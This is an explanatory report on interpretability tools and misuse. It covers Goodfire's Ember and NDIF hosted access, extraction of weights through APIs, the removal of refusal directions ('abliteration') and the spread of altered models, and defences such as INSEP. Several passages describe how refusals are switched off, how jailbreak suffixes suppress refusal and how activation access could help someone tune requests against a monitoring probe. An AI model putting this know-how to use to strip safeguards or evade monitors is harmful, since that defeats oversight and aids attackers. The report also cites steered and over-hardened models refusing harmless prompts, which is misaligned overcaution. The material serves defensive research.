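Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 with two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It had trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer of each, using a large public collection of chatbot conversations, and labelled the resulting features. In the larger model, about 121 features were active at a time.

Users could find a feature by browsing a map that placed similar features close together. They could also type a short description of the behaviour they wanted, and a tool called Auto Steer would choose the features and their strengths. Raising a feature's value steered the model, much like adding 4v in the three-number example.

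Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* demonstrates this with a feature for talking like a pirate. The researchers asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy and turned the feature up in steps:

| Strength | Llama's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | Pirate speech throughout |
| 0.6 | Most facts correct, but not the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with some quantities in nautical units such as knots |
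| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong |

Claude still gave the answers a high score at 1.4 because it was asked to grade only their coherence and pirate style, not their accuracy. Side effects like these would hinder an attacker who needs accurate technical instructions, but not one who only wants offensive text.

Ember also had defensive uses. Goodfire built a version of Llama that turned up its own refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak pattern, and reported that this made the model drastically more robust. Users could also read features without changing them. In one test, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy from just three features, including one for "partial ownership stakes".

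### Ember's safeguards

McGrath lists three protections in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. Goodfire removed features associated with harmful, explicit or malicious content. It filtered what users typed and what the model wrote. It also let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features, and assessed each request.

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. These figures overstate how many features were harmful because they include "dead" features, which almost never activate. Most of the harmful features were about graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAEs learned from the chatbot conversations.

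The refusal feature was harder to classify. Turning it up blocks jailbreaks, but turning it down could make the model comply with harmful requests. Goodfire does not say whether it stopped users from turning the feature down. If users could do so, the filters on inputs and outputs were the main remaining obstacle to misuse.

After a host removes a feature from the menu, the model still contains the concept, and users may be able to reproduce the feature's effect by combining other features. In the three-number example, suppose a host removed the harmful direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) but left features with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second would have the same effect as adding the removed feature. But a user would have to know which combination to try, and Ember did not reveal the directions it had removed, so the restriction was probably a real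 obstacle for someone with no other access to the model.

Few people were limited to hosted access, because anyone could download Llama from Meta. Anyone who did could train an SAE without removing any features, or skip the SAE and subtract one average activation from another. Goodfire made this easier in January 2025 with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, which offers the SAEs behind Ember for download and does not mention removing any features from them. People who combined these SAEs with Meta's weights could do what Ember's users did, but without the filters or vetting.

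Goodfire argued that releasing SAEs for the leading open models of 2024 would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons, because the models were not capable enough. That is a reasonable defence of the release, but it depends on how capable the model is, so a host would need to repeat the assessment for each stronger model. Goodfire promised to develop safety evaluations as its work grew.

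In February 2026 Goodfire withdrew Ember's SAE demo and API without giving a reason in its notice. This ended hosted access for every user at once, which only a host can do. It could not affect copies of the SAEs and Llama that people had already downloaded.

### One experiment on NDIF

NDIF lets researchers write their own experiments rather than choose from a fixed set. They use NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. Northeastern University developed NDIF with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it.

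Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example with Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the". A researcher wants to set three neurons (single numbers inside a layer) to 10 at the last token and see which word the model predicts next. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, which gives the shape of every layer but contains no weights.
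2. The researcher writes three lines of code. One names the prompt, one sets the neurons to 10, and one marks the model's output for saving. NNsight does not carry out these instructions yet. It records them as an intervention graph, a diagram of operations in which arrows connect each operation to those that need its result.
3. NNsight converts the graph into a text format and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF puts the request in the queue for Llama 3.1 8B, which is already in its chips' memory. When a model is too big for one chip, several chips hold parts of it, and each part receives the whole graph.
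5. The server runs the model on the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, it overwrites the three numbers and lets the remaining layers continue.
6. The server stores the output and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads it and looks up the most probable word. The word is now "lie" instead of "truth".

The weights stay on NDIF's servers throughout, and the next user gets an unaltered model.

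An intervention graph connects to the model through "getters", which copy values out of the model's computation, and "setters", which write values back in. The example needs a setter for the neurons and a getter for the output. The intervention graph and the model's computation graph together cannot contain a loop, so an edit at layer 16 can't depend on an activation from layer 20 of the same run, because the edit would change that activation.

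This design would make permissions fairly easy to enforce, because a host could offer read-only access by rejecting every graph that contains a setter. Anthropic's internal system Garçon, by contrast, runs whatever code its researchers submit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes it unsafe for several users to share one running model, so each user needs a separate copy.

### What NDIF's users can read and change

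NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from DeepSeek's R1 family. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds a small open-weight model from OpenAI and an image generator. All of these are open models, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights.

Users can read and change any activation and compute gradients. They can also train a probe or a small set of extra weights on the server and download the result. They can't alter the shared weights but can work with a copy of them, which is harmless when the weights are already public. The host of a closed model would have to forbid such copies.

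| | Ember | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| What users can read | The strength of labelled features | Any activation or gradient |
| What users can change | Features that Goodfire left on the menu | Any activation, plus small trained additions |
| Who can use it | The public, with vetting for removed features | Researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator |
| Checks on use | Filters on inputs and outputs | Accounts, and permission from the model's publisher |

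According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users create accounts through CILogin, a login service for researchers. They also need the publisher's permission to download a model's outline from Hugging Face, so a publisher that denies someone access there also blocks them from using the model on NDIF.

Every experiment arrives as a complete graph, so the operator could store it, link it to an account and inspect it before running it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues urge people to monitor how others use their tools, but the protections they describe mainly stop users from interfering with one another and enforce publishers' permissions. They don't describe any screening for harmful purposes or filtering of what the models write.

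Such screening would be harder for NDIF than it was for Ember. Goodfire had labelled its features, so it knew roughly what each control did. An NDIF user can add any vector to an activation, and an operator who reads the graph sees the vector only as thousands of numbers, which show that the user is steering the model but not towards what behaviour. The operator could apply the same edit while the model answers a standard set of harmful requests, and reject the edit if the model stops refusing them. That would use extra computing power for every new edit, and an edit that passes might still weaken refusals of requests outside the set.

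### Speed, and who benefits

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF on activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In one example, the model reads a sentence about the city where the Louvre is, but receives the activation for "Colosseum" from another sentence. It then predicts "Rome" instead of "Paris". The table compares NDIF with a research cluster where the user has to load the model first. OPT is an older family of open models from Meta.

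| Model | Loading on a cluster | Loading through NDIF | Patching on a cluster | Patching through NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NDIF improves running time for models with at least 3 billion weights, but their detailed timings show an improvement only when loading time is included. The patching itself was slower through NDIF at every size they tested. With Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saves about 43 seconds of loading but loses about 0.4 seconds on each batch, so a researcher with a suitable cluster would finish sooner on that cluster for jobs longer than about 114 batches.

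NDIF and Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run part of a model, were about equally fast at ordinary text generation. NDIF was much faster for experiments that change activations, because it does the work on the server, whereas Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer and back. However, in a test with up to 100 simulated users, NDIF's typical waiting time grew roughly in proportion to their number, because the server handled one request at a time.

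The greater benefit of hosted access is to researchers without a computing cluster. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of chip memory just to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that researchers mostly studied small models. The median published model was 2.7 times the size of the median model studied in those papers in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times by 2024.

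NDIF offers the same help to an attacker who can't afford to run a large open model. It supplies only the hardware, since the weights are already public. An attacker would also take a risk by using an account tied to a university, whereas a rented server would leave no record with NDIF. NDIF therefore probably helps defenders more, although nobody has measured this.

### Neuronpedia's demonstrations

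Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts demonstrations that require no programming. In October 2026 it added one that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) built to show their "J++ lens" on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The lens translates an activation in the middle of a model into concepts the model is representing there.

The researchers make a lens from Jacobians, which are tables of gradients. Each table records how much a small change in each number of an activation changes each number in a later part of the model. An earlier version of the lens averaged these tables over many positions in many texts, but some positions gave very noisy results. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This produces one matrix per layer, and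 multiplying an activation by that matrix gives the reading.

Computing the lens requires gradients, but applying it does not. A company could therefore compute a lens for a closed model and let outsiders see only the readings. The outsiders would have to trust that the company had built the lens properly. With Qwen, they can check this themselves because Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code and lenses.

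### Hosting a model whose weights stay private

NDIF's founders hope that developers of closed models will adopt their system. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) presents hosting as a middle way between closed models, which outsiders can't examine, and open models, which publishers can't withdraw after release. Bau's example of an open model is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children. Its publisher could do little about this because so many people had copies.

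Under Bau's proposal, users would sign contracts that forbid them to extract the weights, and the host would limit how much data can leave its servers. Customers who adapt a model may not want to show their data to its developer, which could become a competitor. A neutral organisation could therefore run the service. Bau suggests the National Science Foundation's service as the first neutral host.

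A limit on outgoing data is practical because NNsight does the calculations on the server. Suppose a closed model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total, and the host limits downloads to 10 gigabytes a day across all users. Copying the model would take 200 days, even if nobody else downloaded anything. Ordinary research would need far less data. For example, a steering direction of 8,192 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes, so the daily limit would allow about 600,000 of them.

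An attacker could shorten the 200 days to 20 by compressing the weights to a tenth of their size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server and smuggles the weights out in the model's responses to fake accounts. Hosts should base their limits on a model's compressed size. They should also apply those limits to all accounts combined, because a limit on each account would not stop someone who opened thousands.

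### What leaked from ordinary interfaces

Even text-only services have revealed some of their models' weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the exact width (how many numbers each activation vector contains) of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering their last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the research and confirmed the results.

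The last layer is exposed because it turns a fairly short activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A toy model might have two numbers in its last activation and three possible tokens, A, B and C. A's score is the first number, B's is the second, and C's is their sum. One prompt might produce the scores 2, 3 and 5, and another 4, 1 and 5. Someone who sees only the scores will soon notice that the third is always the sum of the other two. They can infer that the activation contains two numbers, and they have learned something about the weights that produce the scores. Real models have the same kind of regularity, with thousands of numbers in the activation and tens of thousands of tokens.

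Carlini and colleagues recovered only a small part of the model. In the open model LLaMA 65B, a matrix of this kind has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. They also recovered it only up to an unknown change of coordinates, so an attacker would not learn from it how to write a steering direction for the model. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer.

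Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, a number OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that withholding a result achieves little when other people can easily find it themselves.

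Carlini and colleagues concentrated on defences. Their attack depended on optional settings that let software developers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the model's probabilities, and it was ten times cheaper when both could be used at once. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious complete fix that would leave the interface equally useful, and suggested that providers might prefer to keep the leak. The pattern in a model's scores identifies the model, so customers could use it to check whether a company had secretly changed the model it was serving.

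### What activation access would add

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the last layer, because the layers before it contain nonlinear steps that an outsider can't easily undo. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies a simplified setting in which the weights of attention, a central part of transformers, are recovered from a model's outputs alone. Its results have no immediate implications for real services.

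Hosted access to activations makes a model's weights much easier to recover. A transformer contains many linear steps, each of which multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights. A user who can read the vector before and after such a step can, in principle, solve for the matrix. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million weights. Each pair of readings gives 8,192 equations, so 8,192 sufficiently varied pairs would be enough, though rounding would make the recovered weights less exact.

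Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Milli and colleagues showing that gradients are enough to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly. The method does not work on large language models, but the result supports Charnock and colleagues' warning that activations and gradients can reveal parts of the weights.

Bau's limit on outgoing data would still protect the model as a whole, because any method of stealing the weights has to move about as much data off the server as the compressed model contains. The protection is weaker if the closed model is a modified version of an open one, since the attacker then needs only the differences. The limit also does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, which are available through the ordinary text service.

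Smaller secrets would fit easily under the limit. A layer the size of LLaMA 65B's last one would take up about half a gigabyte, and a refusal direction only a few kilobytes. A thief who stole a refusal direction from a closed model could apply it only through the same service, and only if that service lets users write to activations.

### The permissions that matter most

For a closed model, write access to activations is the most dangerous permission to grant. A user who can change activations and read the model's full answers could weaken its refusals and then ask for anything, without stealing the weights. Auditors also need write access, for example to make a model less likely to treat a prompt as a test, but they don't always need to see the full answers. NDIF can already calculate a measurement on the server and return only that. A host could let an auditor steer the model while it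 responds to 1,000 harmful requests, and report only how often the model complied. The auditor would then have to trust the host's grading or inspect a sample of answers under supervision.

Read-only access is safer, but it could weaken a hidden monitor. A user who can see the activations can train a probe much like the developer's and see how rewording a request changes the probe's score. Similar scores have already helped government evaluators test Anthropic's safeguards. A host could reduce this risk by returning activations only for prompts it has approved, but that would make the service less useful for open-ended research.

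Gradients help both attackers and auditors search for weaknesses more efficiently. A host should give gradients only to vetted users, or compute tools such as the J++ lens on its own servers and share only the readings.

Logging makes each of these permissions less risky to grant. A host that sees someone testing hundreds of rewordings of the same harmful request can suspend the account before the search succeeds. It can also withdraw a permission that turns out to be dangerous, as OpenAI and Google did with their interface settings. Logging is of little use for a model like Llama, because a user can avoid it by downloading the weights and running the same experiment on their own hardware.

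## Removal of refusals from open-weight models

A person who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals. Interpretability researchers found a simple way to do this in 2024, and people have since used it to make thousands of altered models. The defenders here are the developers and researchers who want refusals to stay in place, and the attackers are people who remove them to get help with harmful tasks. Many people use altered models for other reasons.

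### A single direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated how a chat model comes to refuse a request. They first looked for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce the behaviour. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post that previewed their work, they found the rough outline of one but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler idea, that many different harmful requests produce the same feature inside the model, and that this feature triggers the refusal.

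If the idea is right, removing the feature's direction from the activations should stop the model refusing, and adding the direction should make it refuse harmless requests. The researchers found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and confirmed both predictions.

For the preview, the researchers used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud and malware. They counted refusals by looking for typical phrases such as apologies. They also used a second model to judge whether each answer was harmful, because a damaged model might stop apologising and still produce nothing of use. In the opposite test, they added the refusal direction while Gemma 7B, a small Google model, answered ordinary requests. The model refused to list five books about machine learning, and its reply called this "unethical and potentially harmful".

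Each request's activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for harmful requests form one cluster and those for harmless requests form another, separated along a single direction. Removing that direction flattens the space, as a shadow loses the depth of the object that casts it. The clusters then overlap, and the later layers no longer receive the signal that would have led to a refusal. The rest of the activation remains, and the altered models scored about as well as the originals on most tests of ability. They did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that includes questions about conspiracy theories and other subjects close to those that models refuse.

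The researchers did not claim to know what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, summarises later work that found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction that represents harm in a request from another that produces the refusal. A single direction therefore does not fully explain refusal, but it was enough to switch the behaviour off.

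### What a text-only user can do with the finding

A customer who exchanges only text with Claude or Gemini cannot find or subtract the model's refusal direction, but text can still affect it indirectly. Arditi and colleagues studied adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text that attackers add to a request, and found that in one model they worked by suppressing the refusal direction. But an attacker has to search for a string that works on the particular model, and the company can block the string on its servers once it notices.

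Editing the weights themselves can make the same change, so that the model never produces the refusal direction. The edited model is an ordinary file that runs in the usual software. Anyone who downloads a copy gets a model without refusals, and doesn't need to search for the refusal direction, understand activations, or know that the direction exists.

### Detecting harm and testing safeguards

The same research helps defenders detect harmful requests. According to the forum post, Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that directions in the open chat model Vicuna 13B distinguished harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy. Adding adversarial suffixes lowered the model's refusal rate but did not significantly reduce that accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

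A company that serves an open-weight model to customers could therefore use a probe, as Google does with Gemini, to catch some requests that get past the model's refusals. But the published evidence concerns jailbreaks, so the company would have to check that the signal is still present in a model whose weights someone has edited.

Removing refusals is also a good way to test a safeguard. Tests of the intact model don't show what it could do for someone who removes its refusals, so the developer has to remove them before release and measure the model's dangerous abilities directly. If the altered model gives little useful help with weapons or cyberattacks, its fragile refusals matter much less.

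### More than 6,500 altered models

Hobbyists adapted the technique and called it "abliteration". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumbered those altered by any other method, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a July figure of more than 6,500, but this also includes models with labels such as "uncensored".

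These counts show that people like making altered models, but they are weak evidence of how much people use the models, or for what. Many of the models may have hardly any users, while three of those with "abliterated" in their names had more than 100,000 downloads each. Because the models run on private computers, their original developers can't see what people ask them.

The evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack on a building. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user recommended a tool for removing refusals to another who was planning scam calls. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, worried less about the information these models provide than about the encouragement they give. An altered model can keep the cheerful tone of a commercial assistant while praising a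 user's plan to build a bomb.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy doesn't clearly cover a model that has only had its refusals removed, since the person who removed them may have had no such purpose. In early October 2026 the company took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a powerful Chinese model, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered another altered GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and that other people also offered models they advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

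If the policy were enforced by name, creators could easily evade it by renaming their files. A ban on all altered models would be clearer, but it would remove models that people use for legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone is a different matter. Removing these models from the largest platform would probably deter casual users most. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing safeguards, is already working to keep it available if platforms take such models down.

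### Would fine-tuning have done the same?

Arditi and colleagues expected their paper to add no new risk. Researchers had already shown that fine-tuning, or further training, on harmful examples removes refusals at low cost, and the developers of the 13 models had also published the base models, which had no safety training. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their own method was even cheaper, at under $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. They thought a simple demonstration of how fragile refusals are would help people decide whether to release more powerful models, and might lead to better safeguards.

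The paper came out of Neel Nanda's research programme, and in a later comment on the forum post Nanda, who supervised it, admitted one mistake. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and the demand for an easier method surprised him. He thought that low cost, together with other people's tutorials and software, had mattered a great deal to hobbyists with little money. But he still believed that altered models would have been available without the paper, and that its effect on interpretability research outweighed its other effects.

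Finding a refusal direction takes less memory than fine-tuning because it only requires running the model, not calculating how to adjust its weights. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers without making it worse at everything else also takes some skill. Automated software has since eliminated most of the skill needed for the newer, direction-based method. According to NPR, the process can take a few minutes, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said a $400 laptop is now enough for work that once needed a senior data scientist.

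*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods directly on Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful compliance column below gives scores on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that none of the methods trained on. The makers of the fine-tuned version trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for helpful answers to harmful requests.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Weights changed | Harmful compliance | Mathematics | Following instructions | General knowledge |
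|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | None | 27.1 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| Refusal direction removed | 27.6% | 96.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 50.6% | 92.9 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 67.8 |
| 1% of weights restored to base values | 1.0% | 99.3 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| Base model, prompted to act as an assistant | Not applicable | 86.2 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

Both established methods removed nearly all refusals from this model and did little damage. On a smaller Llama model (1 billion weights), three kinds of fine-tuning raised harmful compliance to almost 100, slightly above the 95.8 from removing the direction. One kind cut the mathematics score from 29.5 to 13.5, but another, which penalized drifting from the original model, lowered it only to 27.5. The score was 32.0 after direction removal. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals just as completely, but it takes more care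 to avoid side effects.

The table also shows that a published base model was worse than an altered chat model. The base model answered most harmful requests, but it was nearly useless at the mathematics test and poor at following instructions.

The cost of removing refusals hardly matters for a popular model, because one person can do the work and everyone else can download the result. If 100,000 people download the altered model, a $5 removal costs a two-hundredth of a cent per download, and $5,000 of fine-tuning costs five cents. A cheap method matters more for models that few people want, and for new ones, which somebody can alter soon after release. Interpretability probably increased the number and variety of altered models much more than it increased what a determined attacker could do.

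### What 1% of the weights reveals

Arora and colleagues studied the broader question of which parts of a model cause a given behaviour. Training turns a base model into a chat model by changing its weights. Their method compares the two versions and ranks groups of weights by how much their changes contribute to refusing. The method is named after Russian nesting dolls because the top 1% of the ranking sits inside the top 2%, and so on.

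Restoring the top-ranked 1% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights to their values in the base model was enough to remove its refusals. For the model with 1 billion weights, it took 2%. Using an older ranking method to choose 1% of the larger model's weights raised harmful compliance almost as much, but lowered the score for following instructions from 74.7 to 47.5. The newer ranking had separated refusal from the useful things the model learned in the same training.

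This suggests that safety training made a small and rather isolated change to these models, which helps explain why people can undo it without harming the models' other abilities. An auditor could use the same measurement to compare safeguards by how much of a model someone has to restore before it stops refusing. Removing refusals would be much less attractive if it also removed the model's ability to do mathematics.

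Changing a smaller share of a model file does not in itself help attackers, since a computer can change 27.6% of the file as easily as 1%. Producing the ranking also requires training, so the older method remains easier for someone who only wants a model without refusals. The experiments covered two small models from one family, so the percentages may differ in larger models or those with stronger safeguards.

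Arora and colleagues also point out the risk of publishing a base model beside a safety-trained one, because the base model supplies the original values. Withholding the base model would block this method, but someone could still fine-tune the chat model or remove its refusal direction. Researchers would also lose the comparison that made the study possible.

### For and against open weights

The best argument for open weights is that outsiders can study the models without permission. Arditi and colleagues could test 13 models from several companies, including companies that might not have welcomed the result. Dingeto's audit of a natural language autoencoder also depended on an open model.

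Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, and that its users can adapt it to their own needs. Users of a closed model have to trust that the company is serving the model it advertises and that an update won't change its behaviour. Defenders sometimes need a model that does not refuse. Police may want to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers have to write attack code to test whether a system can withstand it. A company with a closed model can make exceptions for such people, as Google does with its cyber defenders, but the company decides who qualifies.

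Weidmann told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". That is a reasonable worry about a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. It is a weaker defence of removing every safeguard, because a government or company could also use an altered model against people with less power.

On security, Zingg and colleagues dispute the comparison that supporters of open weights often make with open-source software, where many reviewers can find and fix faults. Weights don't reveal a model's behaviour the way code reveals a program's, and a few poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor that is hard to find. Models are also harder to patch than software, because light repairs such as further safety training don't hold up well. Outside researchers' findings may therefore help improve the next model more than the copies already in use.

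This disadvantage grows with the model's abilities. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights because it thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release them immediately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. The delay gave those partners a head start, but once the weights were public, the company could no longer choose who used the model.

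Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested the released model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. In a separate test, the researchers removed the model's safety restrictions, and it complied with every harmful request. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from the comparison. Still, interpretability appears to have added little to the danger in this case, because simple techniques already defeated the refusals most of the time.

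The model's abilities matter more. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether models could build working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The GLM-5.3 model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 successes of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

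In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe drew a different lesson from the previous GLM model. Saxe argued that open weights already let attackers run long hacking tasks unobserved, so a company that restricts its best closed model mainly holds back defenders. This argument is strongest for defenders outside the trusted group, who may have to protect their systems with the same open models that attackers use. It is a better argument for giving defenders wider access to closed models than for publishing stronger weights, which would also help attackers.

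Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its weights came out, although critics had feared a wave of attacks, according to the AI commentator Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. However, investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, and a month is little time for an attack to be planned, carried out and traced.

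## Defences for released weights

The refusals in most open models were not designed to resist editing. Researchers have begun to use what they know about refusal to make it harder to remove, so that developers could protect a model before releasing it. The defenders are these developers and the companies that host open models for customers. The attackers are people who download a model and want it without its refusals, and customers who want harmful help from a hosted copy.

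### Closing the gap between harmful and harmless

The usual way to remove refusals depends on the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. If the two averages were nearly the same, subtracting one from the other would reveal very little. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train models to have this property. They score each activation along the refusal direction and measure how separable the two groups are:

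separability = (difference between the average scores)² / (sum of the two variances)

In the three-number example, harmful texts scored 6.4 on average and harmless texts 1.4. If each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 5²/2 = 12.5. Training might bring the averages to 4.0 and 3.5, which would lower the separability to 0.5²/2 = 0.125. The model can't lower separability by making all its activations smaller, because that would shrink the spread along with the gap between the averages.

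Each training step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. A search picks the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart, and training makes those harder to tell apart. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing the harmful requests it refused before and answering the harmless ones. The model also learns to refuse when someone has written an agreeable opening to its answer.

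In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues found that the refusal direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before this training and 48.8% of the time, about chance, afterwards. But another direction, which corrects for how the activations scatter, still ranked them correctly 99.9% of the time. Removing that direction did not bring back harmful answers, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is rarely the best one for changing it. Because the direction still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, a company hosting the hardened model could monitor it with a probe.

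### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

Brugere and colleagues then compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion weights. ART, AMRA and ReFAT are meant to protect refusals from this kind of editing, while RR, LAT and Booster are meant to make safety training sturdier in general. Of the five attacks, four edit the weights and the fifth supplies the agreeable opening.

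A classifier scored how far each answer complied with a harmful request, from 0 to 1. A low score is not always good news, because a model that produces gibberish also scores close to 0. The researchers therefore measured whether answers were coherent and direct, how often the model refused harmless prompts, and how well it did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They combined everything into one overall score:

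overall = (1 − harm) × (worst of the three behaviour scores) × (share of the MMLU score kept)

On Qwen 2.5 7B, AMRA had slightly lower average harm than INSEP, 0.063 against 0.075. But only 53% of AMRA's answers addressed the question, and its MMLU score fell from 78.2% to 66.3%. Its overall score is 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.42. INSEP kept its full MMLU score and refused 6.4% of harmless prompts, so its overall score is 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87.

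The table averages results over the models, except in the last column, which shows each defence on the model where it refused the most harmless prompts. Many of those prompts are deliberately borderline.

| Defence | Harm after attack | Overall score | Overall score under the worst attack | Harmless prompts refused, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 22% |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 46% |
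| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 87% |
| RR | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 25% |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 17% |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 30% |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 10% |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 7% |

INSEP clearly did best, and its lead was largest under the worst attack. Its main drawback was that it led models to refuse more harmless prompts, especially Microsoft's Phi-4. It did not lower MMLU scores on Qwen 2.5 7B or the two smallest models. LAT's results show why the harm score alone was not enough. On Llama 3.2 1B, LAT had a harm score of about 0.003, but the model refused 87% of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%.

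Brugere and colleagues designed both INSEP and the test, and they ran the other defences at their published settings. When they tuned five of those defences on Qwen, with 100 training runs each, RR's score improved from 0.459 to 0.763. That is still below INSEP's untuned score, but it suggests that the published settings made some of the other defences look worse than they are.

INSEP's designers trained it on activations at the last token of the prompt, where it protects best. When attacks on Llama 3.2 1B could also use the four tokens before that, the worst harm score reached 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions reduced the worst score to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps.

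### Decoys

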